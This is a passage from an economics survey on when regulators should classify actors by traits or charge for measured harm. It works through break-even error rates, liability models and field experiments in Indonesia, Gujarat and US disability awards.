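| Ignored | 0.290 in all | 0.050 | 0 | 0.151 |
| Used, and firms always truthful | 0.144, 0.290, 0.585 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.140 |
| Used, with verification | 0.146, 0.386, 0.386 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.148 |
| Used at face value | 0.144 in effect | 0.013 | 0 | 0.186 |

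Truthful data would reduce the tax gap by 0.011, about 7%. If firms can lie, the authority keeps only a third of that gain. Verification takes less than a tenth of its budget, and the larger loss comes from having to treat firms more alike, with the two upper classes given the same cutoff. If the authority believes whatever firms report, the tax gap is 23% larger than if it had not asked them to report.

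The figure for face-value data describes an unusually passive authority, which leaves about three quarters of its budget unspent because it doesn't respond when firms crowd into the class with the fewest audits. An authority that noticed could return to a single cutoff and a gap of 0.151. The illustration also assumes very weak enforcement. Its parameters imply that average tax due is about 0.22, so firms evade roughly two thirds of it even when the authority ignores the class data. The sizes of the differences are therefore much less reliable than their order, which Hämäläinen and colleagues prove in general.

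They also give a case in which informative data are worthless because verifying a class costs 95% as much as a profit audit. Truthful data would reduce the gap from 0.32 to 0.095, but the authority cannot afford the checks that would keep firms honest, so it ignores the data and the gap stays at 0.32.

### When the trait itself changes

People can also respond to a classification by changing what they do. Suppose a firm saves an amount r if the regulator treats it as safe. A firm that takes precautions gets this treatment with probability 1 − α, and a firm that does not gets it with probability β. Precautions are therefore worth taking if they cost less than

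r × (1 − α − β)

Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, derive this condition in terms of true and false positive rates. If r is 100, firms will spend up to 80 on precautions when both error rates are 10%, but at most 20 when both are 40%. The classification carries no information when α + β = 1, so it gives nobody an incentive to behave well.

The most accurate classification does not always produce the best behaviour. In an example from *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (Penn 2025), people decide whether to comply with a rule, and an algorithm receives only a noisy score that tends to be higher for those who comply. The algorithm then rewards some people and penalises the rest. The first row of this table follows from Penn's equations, and the other two rows are from her paper.

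| Who gets the reward | Correct classifications | People who comply |
|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.5 | 69% | 88% |
| Scores above −0.1 | 79% | 81% |
| Scores below −1.4 | 80% | 13% |

The last rule rewards the people who look least compliant. This gives everyone a reason not to comply, and once almost nobody does, the algorithm can classify people with few mistakes. A regulator that cared only about minimizing classification error would therefore choose this rule. Penn and Patty show that other objectives, such as ensuring that a minimum share of the people rewarded deserve the reward, exclude such perverse rules. When people can also cheat by buying a misleading score, the best rule may reward only scores within a middle band, or only scores outside it.

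A regulator can influence whether people cheat or really improve. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, give the example of a loan applicant who falls short of the required score. She can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or overstate her assets at a cost of 0.2, and getting caught costs her another 2. If the lender detects 5% of false statements, lying costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so she lies. If it detects 40%, lying costs 1.0 on average, so she earns the credential. The two options cost the same at a detection rate of 20%.

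A trait that people can fake may therefore still be useful if someone checks it. But in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, checks sometimes accuse honest people. Welfare is highest with just enough checking to deter lies, because more would only add false accusations.

### How much weight a tag deserves

Stern's break-even rate ranks two pure systems. A government that can combine a tag with observed behaviour has to decide how far payments should differ between tagged and untagged people. Parsons's example, solved again for other error rates, shows how the answer changes:

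| Errors in each direction | Tagged, not working | Untagged, not working | Share of a perfect tag's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.719 | 0.488 | 69% |
| 10% | 0.667 | 0.490 | 48% |
| 20% | 0.604 | 0.497 | 23% |
| 30% | 0.567 | 0.504 | 9% |
| 40% | 0.544 | 0.514 | 2% |
| 50% | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0 |

The two payments converge gradually as the error rate rises, so the tag does not suddenly stop being useful at any error rate below 50%. It loses most of its value early in that rise, however. This pattern holds for a government that maximizes the sum of utilities. A maxi-min government would give an error-prone tag no weight, as in Stern's model.

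When screening costs money, there is again a break-even error rate. If the office that awards the tags costs 0.4% of consumption, the tag in this example is worth having only if errors stay below about 20%. This rate differs from Stern's because it depends mainly on the cost of screening and on how much the government can already achieve by observing behaviour. Hämäläinen and colleagues propose the same kind of test for tax data, in which the gain from better targeting must cover both the losses from keeping reports honest and the fixed cost of collecting them.

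If people can choose their label, the error rate also depends on how much weight the rule gives that label. In the tax example, firms report their class truthfully when they have nothing to gain from misreporting, so the error rate is zero. When the authority sets different cutoffs for different classes and does not check reports, nearly two thirds of firms report the wrong class. A regulator that measures how well a trait predicts risk before attaching any duty to it may therefore find a low error rate that rises once the duty applies.

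## Theory of controlling harm: a break-even error rate for regulators

Stern's income tax usually falls short of the first best, even though the government in his model measures every income perfectly, because the tax discourages useful work. A charge on harm does not have this drawback. If the regulator can measure the harm, set the charge equal to it and collect the money, classification brings no further benefit. A characteristic-based rule can therefore improve on the charge only when measurement or collection fails, and the break-even error rate depends on how serious those failures are.

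### Why a well-run charge needs no classification

Polinsky and Shavell (1982), in *Pigouvian Taxation with Administrative Costs*, give a short proof that a tax equal to the harm is first best. A firm that gains b(x) from x units of activity and pays a tax of t per unit chooses x to maximize b(x) − tx. If each unit does harm e to outsiders, the socially best x maximizes b(x) − ex. When t = e, these are the same problem, so each firm chooses the level that a fully informed government would order.

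Perfect classification could at best match this result, so the break-even error rate against a perfect charge is zero. But real charges miss some harm and cost money to run.

### The loss per actor under each rule

The formulas in this part are illustrations made for this comparison and don't come from a published model. A share π of actors are risky. Each risky actor will do harm h unless it takes precautions, which cost c and prevent the harm completely. We assume h is larger than c, so these precautions are worth taking. Safe actors do no harm, so any precautions they take are wasted. The loss is the average, across all actors, of the remaining harm plus the cost of precautions and monitoring.

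Under the characteristic-based rule, the regulator orders precautions for every actor it classifies as risky. It misses a share β of risky actors and wrongly burdens a share α of safe ones, so the loss is

L_C = πc + πβ(h − c) + (1 − π)αc

The loss under perfect classification is πc, the cost of precautions by all risky actors. Each missed risky actor adds h − c, because society suffers the harm but saves the cost of precautions. Each false positive adds c, the cost of unnecessary precautions.

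Under the outcome-based rule, everyone faces a charge for measured harm. Reach, r, is the share of risky actors whom the charge induces to take precautions, and m is the cost of monitoring per actor. The loss is

L_O = πc + π(1 − r)(h − c) + m

The charges don't appear because they move money from firms to the treasury without using up resources. Safe actors take no precautions and cost nothing beyond the monitoring.

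The two formulas have nearly the same structure. A risky actor whom the charge fails to influence does as much damage as one whom the classification misses. The characteristic-based rule then has the extra cost of false positives, while the outcome-based rule has the extra cost of monitoring. If both error rates equal δ, setting L_C = L_O gives the break-even rate:

δ̂ = [π(1 − r)(h − c) + m] / [π(h − c) + (1 − π)c]

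With full reach and free monitoring, the numerator is zero and so is δ̂. The rate rises as r falls or m rises.

The illustration assumes that sorting actors costs nothing. If it costs k per actor, m − k replaces m in the numerator. The illustration also assumes that actors obey orders. A risky actor that evades an order does the same damage as one that the regulator missed, so β should include both.

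### A worked example

Suppose 10% of actors are risky, each of them would do harm of 100, and precautions cost 5. The charge reaches 90% of risky actors and monitoring costs 0.5 per actor. The outcome-based rule then loses 0.5 + 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.95 per actor, and the characteristic-based rule loses 0.5 + 14δ. They are equal at

δ̂ = 1.45 / 14 ≈ 0.104

The regulator should therefore prefer to classify actors if it gets fewer than about one in ten wrong. This threshold is close to Stern's base-run figure of 0.087 only by coincidence, since the inputs here are invented. δ̂ falls from 0.104 to 0.05 if precautions cost 20 instead of 5, because false positives become more expensive, and to 0.068 if classifying actors costs as much as monitoring them.

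Reach matters most. Each fall of ten percentage points raises the break-even rate by almost seven.

| Reach (r) | Loss under the outcome-based rule | δ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.036 |
| 0.9 | 1.95 | 0.104 |
| 0.8 | 2.90 | 0.171 |
| 0.7 | 3.85 | 0.239 |
| 0.6 | 4.80 | 0.307 |
| 0.5 | 5.75 | 0.375 |

A regulator could also order everyone to take precautions, without classifying or monitoring anybody, at a cost of only 5 per actor. The last row omits this option, so it appears to recommend classification at any error rate up to 0.375. At that rate, the characteristic-based and outcome-based rules each cost 5.75, so the regulator should use neither. The characteristic-based rule costs less than the blanket order only if 0.5 + 14δ is below 5, which means an error rate below 0.321. The outcome-based rule costs less than the blanket order only if r is above about 0.58.

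The regulator should ignore a classification with 40% errors, even though it still carries information, because a "safe" label is useful only if it makes precautions not worth taking. At that error rate, about 6.9% of the actors labelled safe are risky, so each actor labelled safe does expected harm of 6.9. Precautions cost 5, so the regulator would still want them from these actors. At 32.1% errors, the expected harm of an actor labelled safe is exactly 5. When the average harm per actor is smaller than the cost of precautions, the classification must instead do better than leaving everyone alone.

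### Which errors matter

The two error rates are rarely equal. In the example, with r back at 0.9, the break-even condition is a line:

9.5β + 4.5α = 1.45

A regulator that never misses a risky actor can wrongly flag up to 32% of the safe ones before it does worse than the outcome-based rule, while one that never flags a safe actor can miss only 15% of the risky ones. These errors amount to 29% and 1.5% of all actors, respectively. Judged by overall error rate alone, the first regulator would therefore look about nineteen times worse, although at these limits both do exactly as well as the outcome-based rule. Nineteen is also the ratio of the cost of a missed actor (95) to that of a false positive (5).

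The formula assumes that every risky actor would do the same harm. If the regulator tends to miss the most dangerous ones, β understates the damage. Itkin (2026), in *Selective Control under Noisy Perception*, simulated a related problem with 240 users of an online network and a classifier that sometimes mislabelled their posts. More false positives hardly changed the total value of what people posted, but they raised a measure that combined missed danger, suppressed useful posts, enforcement costs and mistakes at users who link separate communities. That measure more than doubled, from 0.039 to 0.088, partly because of the choice of weights. In Itkin's tests, danger at those users spread further only if content could pass through several people in turn. A regulator therefore needs evidence that some errors do more harm before it gives them extra weight.

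### Firms that cannot pay or escape the bill

Reach depends on what a firm expects to pay. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, studied legal liability, under which a firm pays for harm after it has happened. Liability is an outcome-based rule with a useful feature: the authority does not have to estimate the damage in advance, as it does when it sets a pollution tax. Shavell's firms choose how much to spend on care, x, and minimise

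x + p(x) × q × min{h, y}

where p(x) is the probability of an accident, h is the harm it would do, q is the chance that somebody sues, and y is the value of the firm's assets. A firm with assets of $60,000 and an even chance of being sued treats an accident that does $100,000 of harm as though it did $30,000. It therefore spends too little on care.

In the worked example, a risky firm takes precautions if q × min{h, y} is more than 5. If the authority traces a quarter of the harm to its source, a firm with assets below 20 will ignore the charge. Reach (r) is then 0.9 if a tenth of the risky firms are that poor, and 0.5 if half of them are. If the authority traces only one case in 25, even a rich firm expects to pay just 4, and reach drops to zero. Charging 25 times the harm would make up for this only where firms can pay enough, since a firm with assets below 125 would still not respond.

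Shavell compared liability with a regulatory standard that, like the blanket order above, requires the same care from everyone, because the regulator in his model cannot tell how much harm each firm might do. The best standard is the right level of care for a firm of average risk, so it is too strict for safer firms and too lax for more dangerous ones. He illustrated the comparison with accidents that could do from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, where each extra dollar of care cuts the chance of an accident by about a tenth. The expected costs below, which include care and harm, come from solving his equations.

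| Assets and chance of suit | Liability alone | Standard alone | Both, with the standard adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000, 90% | $94.7 | $96.1 | $94.7 |
| $70,000, 65% | $96.2 | $96.1 | $96.0 |
| $60,000, 50% | $99.4 | $96.1 | $96.1 |

Perfectly chosen care would cost $94.6. In the top row, liability comes close to this cost, even though firms avoid a tenth of the suits and some cannot pay in full. In the bottom row, liability is clearly worse than a single standard for all firms. Shavell also ranks liability ahead of the standard in the middle row, but the equations give a near tie, with the standard about five cents cheaper.

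Firms may not know how dangerous they are, either. In an extension of the model, part of the harm depends on a fact that only the regulator knows, such as the toxicity of a chemical. Firms with $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued act on their best guess about that part. If it is $20,000, twice what firms expect, the regulator should set a standard of $81 of care in addition to liability. If it is zero, the regulator should set no standard, because firms are already careful enough. A regulator that has better information than firms therefore has a reason to set requirements even where firms can pay and victims usually sue.

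Shavell suggests that the law roughly follows this logic. Liability handles cases such as a tree felled onto a neighbour's garage, where the tree's owner knows more about it than any official could, the cause of the damage is obvious, and the owner can usually pay for it. Authorities rely more on regulation for risks such as asbestos, nuclear accidents and drugs with harmful side effects. The losses can exceed a company's assets, an illness may take decades to appear, and a doctor may be unable to say whether a lung cancer came from the patient's workplace. Harm can also be so widely spread that no single victim finds it worth suing. Shavell calls the match approximate because interest groups also influence these choices.

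### Rare and irreversible harm

The size of a single disaster can affect whether a firm takes precautions, even when expected harm stays the same. Suppose a firm has assets of 2,000 and can avoid harm by spending 5. If it would otherwise certainly do harm of 100, it can pay the full charge, so it spends the 5 to avoid it. If it would instead have a one in 1,000 chance of doing harm of 100,000, expected harm is still 100. But the firm can lose at most 2,000, so its expected bill is only 2 and it takes no precautions. Reach falls from one to zero, with no change in the measurement of harm or the honesty of the courts.

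If every risky firm is in this position, the outcome-based rule in the worked example costs 10.5 per actor, more than the 10 that harm would cost without any rule. The regulator's choice is then between classification and a blanket order, and classification costs less if its error rate is below 0.321. Requiring insurance as a condition of operating can restore some of the outcome-based rule's effect on these firms, provided that an insurer will cover the loss and charges careful firms less.

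A charge can deter even irreversible harm. A factory owner who will certainly have to pay for destroying a lake has a reason to protect it, even though the payment cannot bring it back. But regulators usually learn from early outcomes. If a charge for small, repeated spills is too low, officials can see the spills continue and raise it. If a disaster happens only once, they discover a mistake in r only after the harm the charge was meant to prevent. Officials can apply a characteristic-based rule before the harm occurs, but they then have fewer outcomes to show whether they classified firms correctly.

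### What raises the cost of monitoring

In 1977 the economist Donald Wittman described the choice between prior regulation and later liability as one between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. A driver's speed is an input and a collision is an output. One can cost much more to monitor than the other.

Monitoring only after harm can make m small. Shavell (2012) points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that officials ordinarily check compliance with regulation whether or not anything has gone wrong, whereas a court examines a defendant's conduct only after an accident. In the worked example, 1% of all actors still do harm when reach is 0.9. Investigating each case at a cost of 50 would come to 0.5 per actor, the value of m used there. If reach fell to 0.5, there would be five times as many cases and m would rise to 2.5. Investigation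 therefore costs least when the charge already works well.

Other harms need continuous measurement or a tax return from every firm. Polinsky and Shavell worked out how a tax on harm should change when collecting it costs money. If the government spends a fixed amount on each taxed firm, the tax should exceed the harm, because a higher tax drives out firms whose activity is not worth the cost of taxing them. If firms pay that fixed cost, they already account for it when deciding whether to operate, so the tax should equal the harm. Costs that rise with the amount of tax collected, such as the cost of legal disputes, can justify a higher or lower tax when the government pays them and a lower tax when firms do.

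The adjustments can be large. In the numerical example, each unit of activity does $5 of harm. A government cost of $10 per firm raises the best tax to $5.56, and a cost of $50 raises it to $9.88. At $50, however, taxing the average firm costs more than its activity is worth to society after subtracting the harm. A ban that cost nothing to enforce would then be better than any tax that left firms operating. Changing the tax rate can reduce the damage from high administrative costs, but it cannot make a very expensive outcome-based rule worthwhile.

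A cheaper option is to tax something correlated with the harm. Officials can often measure a factory's output at little cost, while measuring its emissions requires instruments and inspections. But a tax on output gives the factory no reason to install a filter, because the tax on each unit is the same however much pollution it causes. Schmutzler and Goulder (1997), in *The choice between emission taxes and output taxes under imperfect monitoring*, found that a pure emission tax is usually not the best policy when monitoring is costly. The conditions that favour a pure output tax include very high monitoring costs and few ways to cut emissions other than producing less. When there are few other ways, little is lost by using a tax that doesn't reward them.

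Franckx and Kampas (2003) examined a special case of that model in a comment with the same title. The firm declares its emissions, pays tax on the declared amount, and faces an expected fine that depends on its true emissions, its declaration and the regulator's monitoring. In their version, the best policy, whenever one exists, taxes both emissions and output. Honest declarations require monitoring, but monitoring distorts the firm's choices, and a tax on output partly corrects the distortion. This result depends on the form of the fine, and they concede that real fines may not meet the required conditions. Schmutzler and Goulder's broader finding, that a pure output tax can sometimes be best, is therefore safer to rely on.

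Limited assets can also make it worthwhile to monitor both inputs and outputs. Hueth and Melkonyan (2003), in *Performance, Process, and Design Standards in Environmental Regulation*, consider a polluting firm that knows more than the regulator about which technology works best. The regulator can prescribe a technology, inspect how the firm operates it, or penalise the firm when pollution is high. If the firm could pay for all the damage and pollution were cheap to measure, the penalty alone would lead the firm to choose the right technology and run it carefully.

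When the damage exceeds the firm's wealth, even the largest possible penalty may lead the firm to choose a good technology but not to operate it carefully enough. The regulator can then use the penalty to influence the choice of technology and inspectors to monitor daily operation. Hueth and Melkonyan see a similar combination in food-safety rules for seafood, meat and juice, where processors identify hazards and keep records while inspectors verify the work. Prescribing a technology makes more sense when the regulator knows nearly as much as the firm and pollution is expensive to measure.

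### Charging for activity when harm is unknown

A regulator may be able to measure how much of a good each person uses without knowing how much harm each unit does. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, studies what such a regulator should do. The regulator knows how strongly people want the good and the average harm per unit, but not whether the people who want it most are the most harmful. It can choose any price schedule, including one in which the price changes with the amount bought, and it judges each schedule by the worst result consistent with what it knows.

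For a harmful good, the best policy under this test is a ceiling on the quantity each person may use. A tax can deter the wrong buyers. Suppose harm averages 10 per unit, the regulator sets a tax of 10, and all the harm comes from the tenth of units whose buyers value them most. Each of those units does harm of 100, but their buyers will pay the tax and continue, while the people who stop buying were doing no harm. A ceiling limits the harmful users whatever they are willing to pay, although it also restricts harmless people who want a lot of the good.

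Some knowledge about who does the harm can reverse this advice. For goods that benefit others, such as vaccines, Kang shows that a uniform subsidy equal to the average benefit is best if the keenest users tend to produce the largest benefits. The same logic suggests a uniform tax on a harmful good if the keenest users tend to do less harm per unit than others. So a regulator may not need a full record of each person's harm before it uses prices, but it does need to know whether keener users tend to do more or less harm per unit.

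The result depends on judging policies by their worst case. A regulator with reasonable evidence that harm is spread widely would probably give up too much by planning for the case in which the keenest users cause all the harm. The result also does not favour classifying people, because the ceiling is the same for everyone. It shows why measuring use is a poor substitute for measuring harm. In the worked example's terms, a tax on use can have a low reach even when the authority meters use perfectly and every user pays.

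### Using both rules

Shavell found that liability and regulation together are better than either alone unless liability works perfectly or hardly works at all. When fear of being sued leads many firms to take more care than the standard requires, the regulator can lower the standard and spare the safest firms some unnecessary expense. In the top row of his example, the best standard drops from about $86 to $70, and the lower standard affects only firms that could do less than about $13,000 of harm.

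Combining the two rules also reduces the loss in the worked example. Suppose the regulator orders precautions for the actors it classifies as risky and applies the charge to everyone else, so it pays for monitoring only the second group. The charge reaches 90% of the risky actors whom the classification missed. With a 10% error rate in each direction, the loss is about 1.46 per actor, compared with 1.90 for classification alone and 1.95 for the charge alone. The combination is best at any error rate between about 5% and 20%. The break-even rate of 10.4% falls inside that range, so a regulator that used it to choose between the two pure rules would overlook a better option.

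That calculation assumes that the charge works as well on the missed actors as on other risky ones. It may work less well, because a small firm can fall below a size threshold and also have too few assets for a large charge to deter it. If the charge works on only half of the missed actors, the loss at a 10% error rate rises to about 1.84, and most of the advantage over either pure rule disappears.

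## Field experiments on targeting and on measuring outcomes

The break-even formulas require error rates observed in practice. Researchers have estimated these by paying for careful measurements of a sample and comparing them with the cheaper official ones. They did this in two randomised experiments, one on classifying households in Indonesia and one on measuring pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. A second experiment in Gujarat tested how a regulator should choose which factories to inspect.

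### Finding poor households in Indonesia

Many poor Indonesians work informally and have no earnings records for officials to check, so the government uses tags to decide who receives aid. The results had been bad enough that over 2,000 village officials refused to take part in the national cash programme. For *Targeting the Poor* (2012), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues worked with the government to compare three methods of choosing recipients in 640 neighbourhoods of about 54 households each. They randomly assigned one method to each neighbourhood, and every household selected received about $3, a little more than a labourer's daily wage.

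In 209 neighbourhoods, officials used a proxy means test, which predicts a household's consumption based on things a visitor can see or easily ask about. They recorded 49 indicators, such as roof type, motorbike ownership and the education of the household head. A formula for each district converted these into predicted consumption per person. The formulas explained about half of the variation in consumption.

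In 214 neighbourhoods, residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest by placing name cards along a string. The other 217 used a hybrid method, in which residents ranked everyone and officials then applied the proxy means test to the lowest-ranked households.

An independent company had already surveyed the consumption of nine households in each neighbourhood. Alatas and colleagues counted a household as poor if it consumed less than about $2 per person per day, adjusted for local prices, and checked each list against the survey.

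| | Proxy means test | Community ranking | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households misclassified | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Non-poor households that received money | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Poor households that received nothing | 52% | 54% | 53% |

The proxy means test made somewhat fewer errors overall, mainly because it paid fewer households just above the poverty line. The differences in the last row are small enough to be due to chance.

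The proxy means test misclassified 30% of households. About 35% of households were poor, and the programme paid 30% of households whichever method it used, so a lottery would have misclassified 44%. The test therefore removed about a third of a lottery's errors. But paying nobody would have misclassified only the 35% who were poor, which is barely worse than the community ranking. Separate error rates for the poor and the non-poor are more informative. The test excluded half of the poor, including 48% of the poorest half of them.

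The 30% is also far above the break-even rate of 8.7% in Stern's base run, but this does not show that Indonesia should have used an income tax instead. A poor household that the test missed received nothing, whereas a misclassified poor household in Stern's model might owe tax. Indonesia also lacked the income records that Stern's non-linear tax requires.

Alatas and colleagues simulated a larger programme that paid about $10 a month. The programme would cut the poverty rate from 33.9% to 31.5% with the proxy means test and to 32.0% with either of the other methods, a difference that could again be due to chance. Three percentage points of classification error therefore had little effect on the poverty rate, because most households the methods treated differently were close to the poverty line.

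### What residents thought of the lists

Residents preferred the community ranking, even though it was less accurate by the government's measure. Among neighbourhood heads, 94% considered it an appropriate method, compared with 57% for the proxy means test and 76% for the hybrid. Complaint boxes contained an average of 0.6 complaints after a community ranking and 1.7 after a proxy means test.

Alatas and colleagues tested whether the ranking made more errors because local leaders steered money to their relatives. They limited a randomly chosen half of the meetings to a few people picked by the neighbourhood head. The error rate in these meetings was about the same as in open meetings, and leaders' families were less likely to receive money under the community ranking than under the proxy means test.

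Fatigue may explain part of the difference. Meetings averaged 1.7 hours, and residents considered the households in random order. They seem to have ranked the first few more accurately than later ones, although the estimate is imprecise.

The more important reason is that residents had a different idea of poverty. Among households with the same consumption per person, they ranked widows as poorer, and larger families as richer because a large family can share costs. The correlation between the final list and neighbours' private opinions was 0.51 under the proxy means test and 0.75 under the community ranking. The community lists also matched people's views of their own poverty more closely.

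Some of the measured "errors" were therefore disagreements about whom the programme should help. The same problem can arise when a regulator classifies firms. An error rate has a clear meaning only if people agree on what makes a firm risky, and critics may consider a classification inaccurate because they are concerned about a different harm.

The hybrid method, which combined the other two, was no more accurate than the community ranking and less popular. It was also the most expensive, at $213 per neighbourhood including residents' time, compared with $153 for the proxy means test and $110 for the community ranking.

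Asking people to apply may work better. In *Targeting the poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues describe a later trial across 600 villages that included self-targeting, in which households apply and officials then check them. Self-targeting reached poorer beneficiaries than a proxy means test did and cost less to administer. This fits Slack and Ulph's argument that applicants can do some of the sorting themselves.

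### Paying pollution auditors to tell the truth

An outcome-based rule avoids guessing who is risky, but somebody has to measure the outcome honestly. In Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must choose and pay a private auditor, who visits three times a year and reports their emissions to the state regulator. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported readings they had not taken.

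Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, more accurate auditors also received higher pay.

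Near the end of the second year, the engineers checked a sample of factories in both groups.

| | Usual system | New incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Average gap between auditors' and engineers' readings, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new incentives reduced this by about 80%. For airborne particles, auditors under the usual system apparently chose numbers that would pass without attracting attention. They placed 73% of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found only 19%.

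The table also shows how poorly the old system detected violations. The engineers found 44% of readings above the limit, so auditors passed at least 65% of the readings they should have reported as violations. With the new incentives, they passed at least 14%. The true shares could be higher, because any clean readings that auditors reported as violations would hide some false passes. The proxy means test in Indonesia missed 52% of poor households, so an outcome-based rule with dishonest measurement can miss as large a share of its targets as a crude tag does.

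Some audit firms worked for factories in both groups at the same time and reported higher pollution where the new incentives applied, so better training or more honest firms cannot explain the improvement. Every factory in the treatment group received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but Duflo and colleagues did not randomise its timing.

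### How much the factories cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions again. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories with the new auditing system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimated effect on air pollution was small and could be due to chance.

A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because the factories with those readings had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

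The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The clean-up seems to have happened mainly at the dirtiest factories, probably because of how the regulator applied penalties. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than 50% above the limit, but in over 70% when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Accurate readings gave the worst polluters a reason to act, but moderate polluters still faced little risk of a serious penalty. In terms of the loss formulas, accurate measurement increased reach (r) only where a serious penalty would follow. A charge on every unit of pollution would give moderate polluters a reason to respond too.

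The regulator also received no audit report from about 30% of the factories each year, a gap that better incentives for auditors cannot fix. The evidence suggests that the dirtiest factories were the least likely to submit a report under the usual system.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's benefits at $7,300 per factory and its costs at $1,300. They warn that the estimate relies on strong assumptions about the damage from pollution and leaves out some of the cost of reducing it.

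### Choosing which factories to inspect

A regulator that cannot measure every factory can inspect the ones it suspects, which is a form of classification, or select factories at random. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) studied this choice with the same regulator in Gujarat.

The sample was 960 highly polluting factories, of which 481 received extra inspections. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre that supported the trial, each of the 481 would receive one inspection in the first quarter of the year and then have a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. This averages about three inspections a year. The regulator could not choose which factories received the extra inspections.

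The number of inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. In a working paper from the same project, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection cost a factory about half as much in the treatment group as in the comparison group. Random visits were less likely to reach the extreme polluters, who bear most of the costs of regulation.

When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, half of them received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to pollute most might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution.

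That threefold advantage comes from a model the researchers fitted to the experimental data. No group in the experiment received the same number of extra inspections at the regulator's discretion, so the experiment provides no direct comparison of the two methods. The advantage may also depend on how the regulator punishes violations. Slides by two of the researchers, Pande and Ryan, for the International Growth Centre (IGC, 2023) describe India's pollution rules as costly, inefficient at getting firms to reduce pollution, and reliant on large, infrequent penalties. If only extreme violations lead to serious penalties, finding moderate ones will achieve little. A regulator that charged for all pollution might gain more from random inspections.

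Even so, the result suggests that a classification with too many errors to justify imposing a requirement may still be accurate enough to guide inspections. If a regulator wrongly suspects a clean factory and inspects it, it wastes one visit, whereas wrongly ordering the factory to install a filter is a much more expensive mistake. Using the classification this way is particularly reasonable if the regulator also continues some random visits, so that it can find polluters it did not suspect.

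### Why these experiments cannot give a break-even rate

Random assignment lets researchers attribute differences in results to the method used. Apart from chance differences between the groups, community ranking caused the additional errors in the neighbourhoods that used it, and the new audits caused factories to pollute less. The independent measurements also provide an estimate of how frequently the official classification or reading was wrong, which ordinary records often lack.

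None of these experiments compared a full characteristic-based rule with a full outcome-based one. All three Indonesian methods classified households. In Gujarat, factories in both groups faced the same emission limits, and only the auditing or inspections differed. Calculating a break-even rate requires every input to the loss formulas for the same actors, so error rates for Indonesian households cannot be combined with the response of Indian factories.

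A direct test might randomly assign whole industrial areas to one of two rules. In some areas, the regulator would require filters at factories of a certain size or type. In the others, it would charge every factory for its measured emissions. Researchers would then add the remaining damage to the costs of filters, monitoring and administration, and compare the totals under the two rules. They would need many areas and a government willing to apply different rules in different areas.

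Researchers would also need to wait long enough for people to adapt. A family has little reason to hide a motorbike for a single payment of $3, but it might hide one for a permanent benefit. Alatas and colleagues cite evidence that people learned to manipulate a proxy means test elsewhere. Outcome measurements can also become less accurate over time. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who check the auditors might eventually collude with them. Error rates from the first year or two of either rule could therefore understate later ones.

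Rare disasters are even harder to study this way. If each factory had a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, an experiment with 473 factories over two years would have about one disaster on average. That would be too few to distinguish a rule that halved the risk from one that did nothing.

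## Administrative records and calibrated estimates

Few programmes are tested in experiments, but most leave records of whom officials paid, rejected or inspected. Researchers can estimate error rates from these records if they have independent evidence of who should have been. They can also use the estimates in an economic model to compare the programme with untried alternatives. The results depend, sometimes heavily, on both the evidence and the model.

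### Disability benefits in the United States

The US Social Security Administration pays disability benefits to people whose health prevents them from doing substantial paid work. Officials make the first decision, and rejected applicants can appeal, usually to an administrative law judge. Running the process, including appeals, costs about $2,000 per application on average.

*How Large are the Classification Errors in the Social Security Disability Award* (Benitez-Silva, Buchinsky and Rust, 2004) estimates how often the final decisions were wrong by comparing them with what applicants told a university survey of older Americans. The survey asked whether a health limitation kept them from doing any work. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate to the agency, but the survey promised confidentiality, and many respondents seem to have trusted that promise. Of those who said they received disability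 benefits, 18% also said their health did not stop them from working.

The comparison covers 387 applications from 1992 to 1996.

| | Awarded benefits | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled, by their own account | 221 | 61 | 282 |
| Not disabled, by their own account | 62 | 43 | 105 |
| Total | 283 | 104 | 387 |

If the survey answers are right, 22% of awards went to people who could work, and 59% of rejected applicants were disabled. In terms of the earlier error rates, the agency wrongly rejected 22% of disabled applicants (β) and wrongly paid 59% of applicants who could work (α). The percentages match because the agency made almost exactly as many awards as there were disabled applicants.

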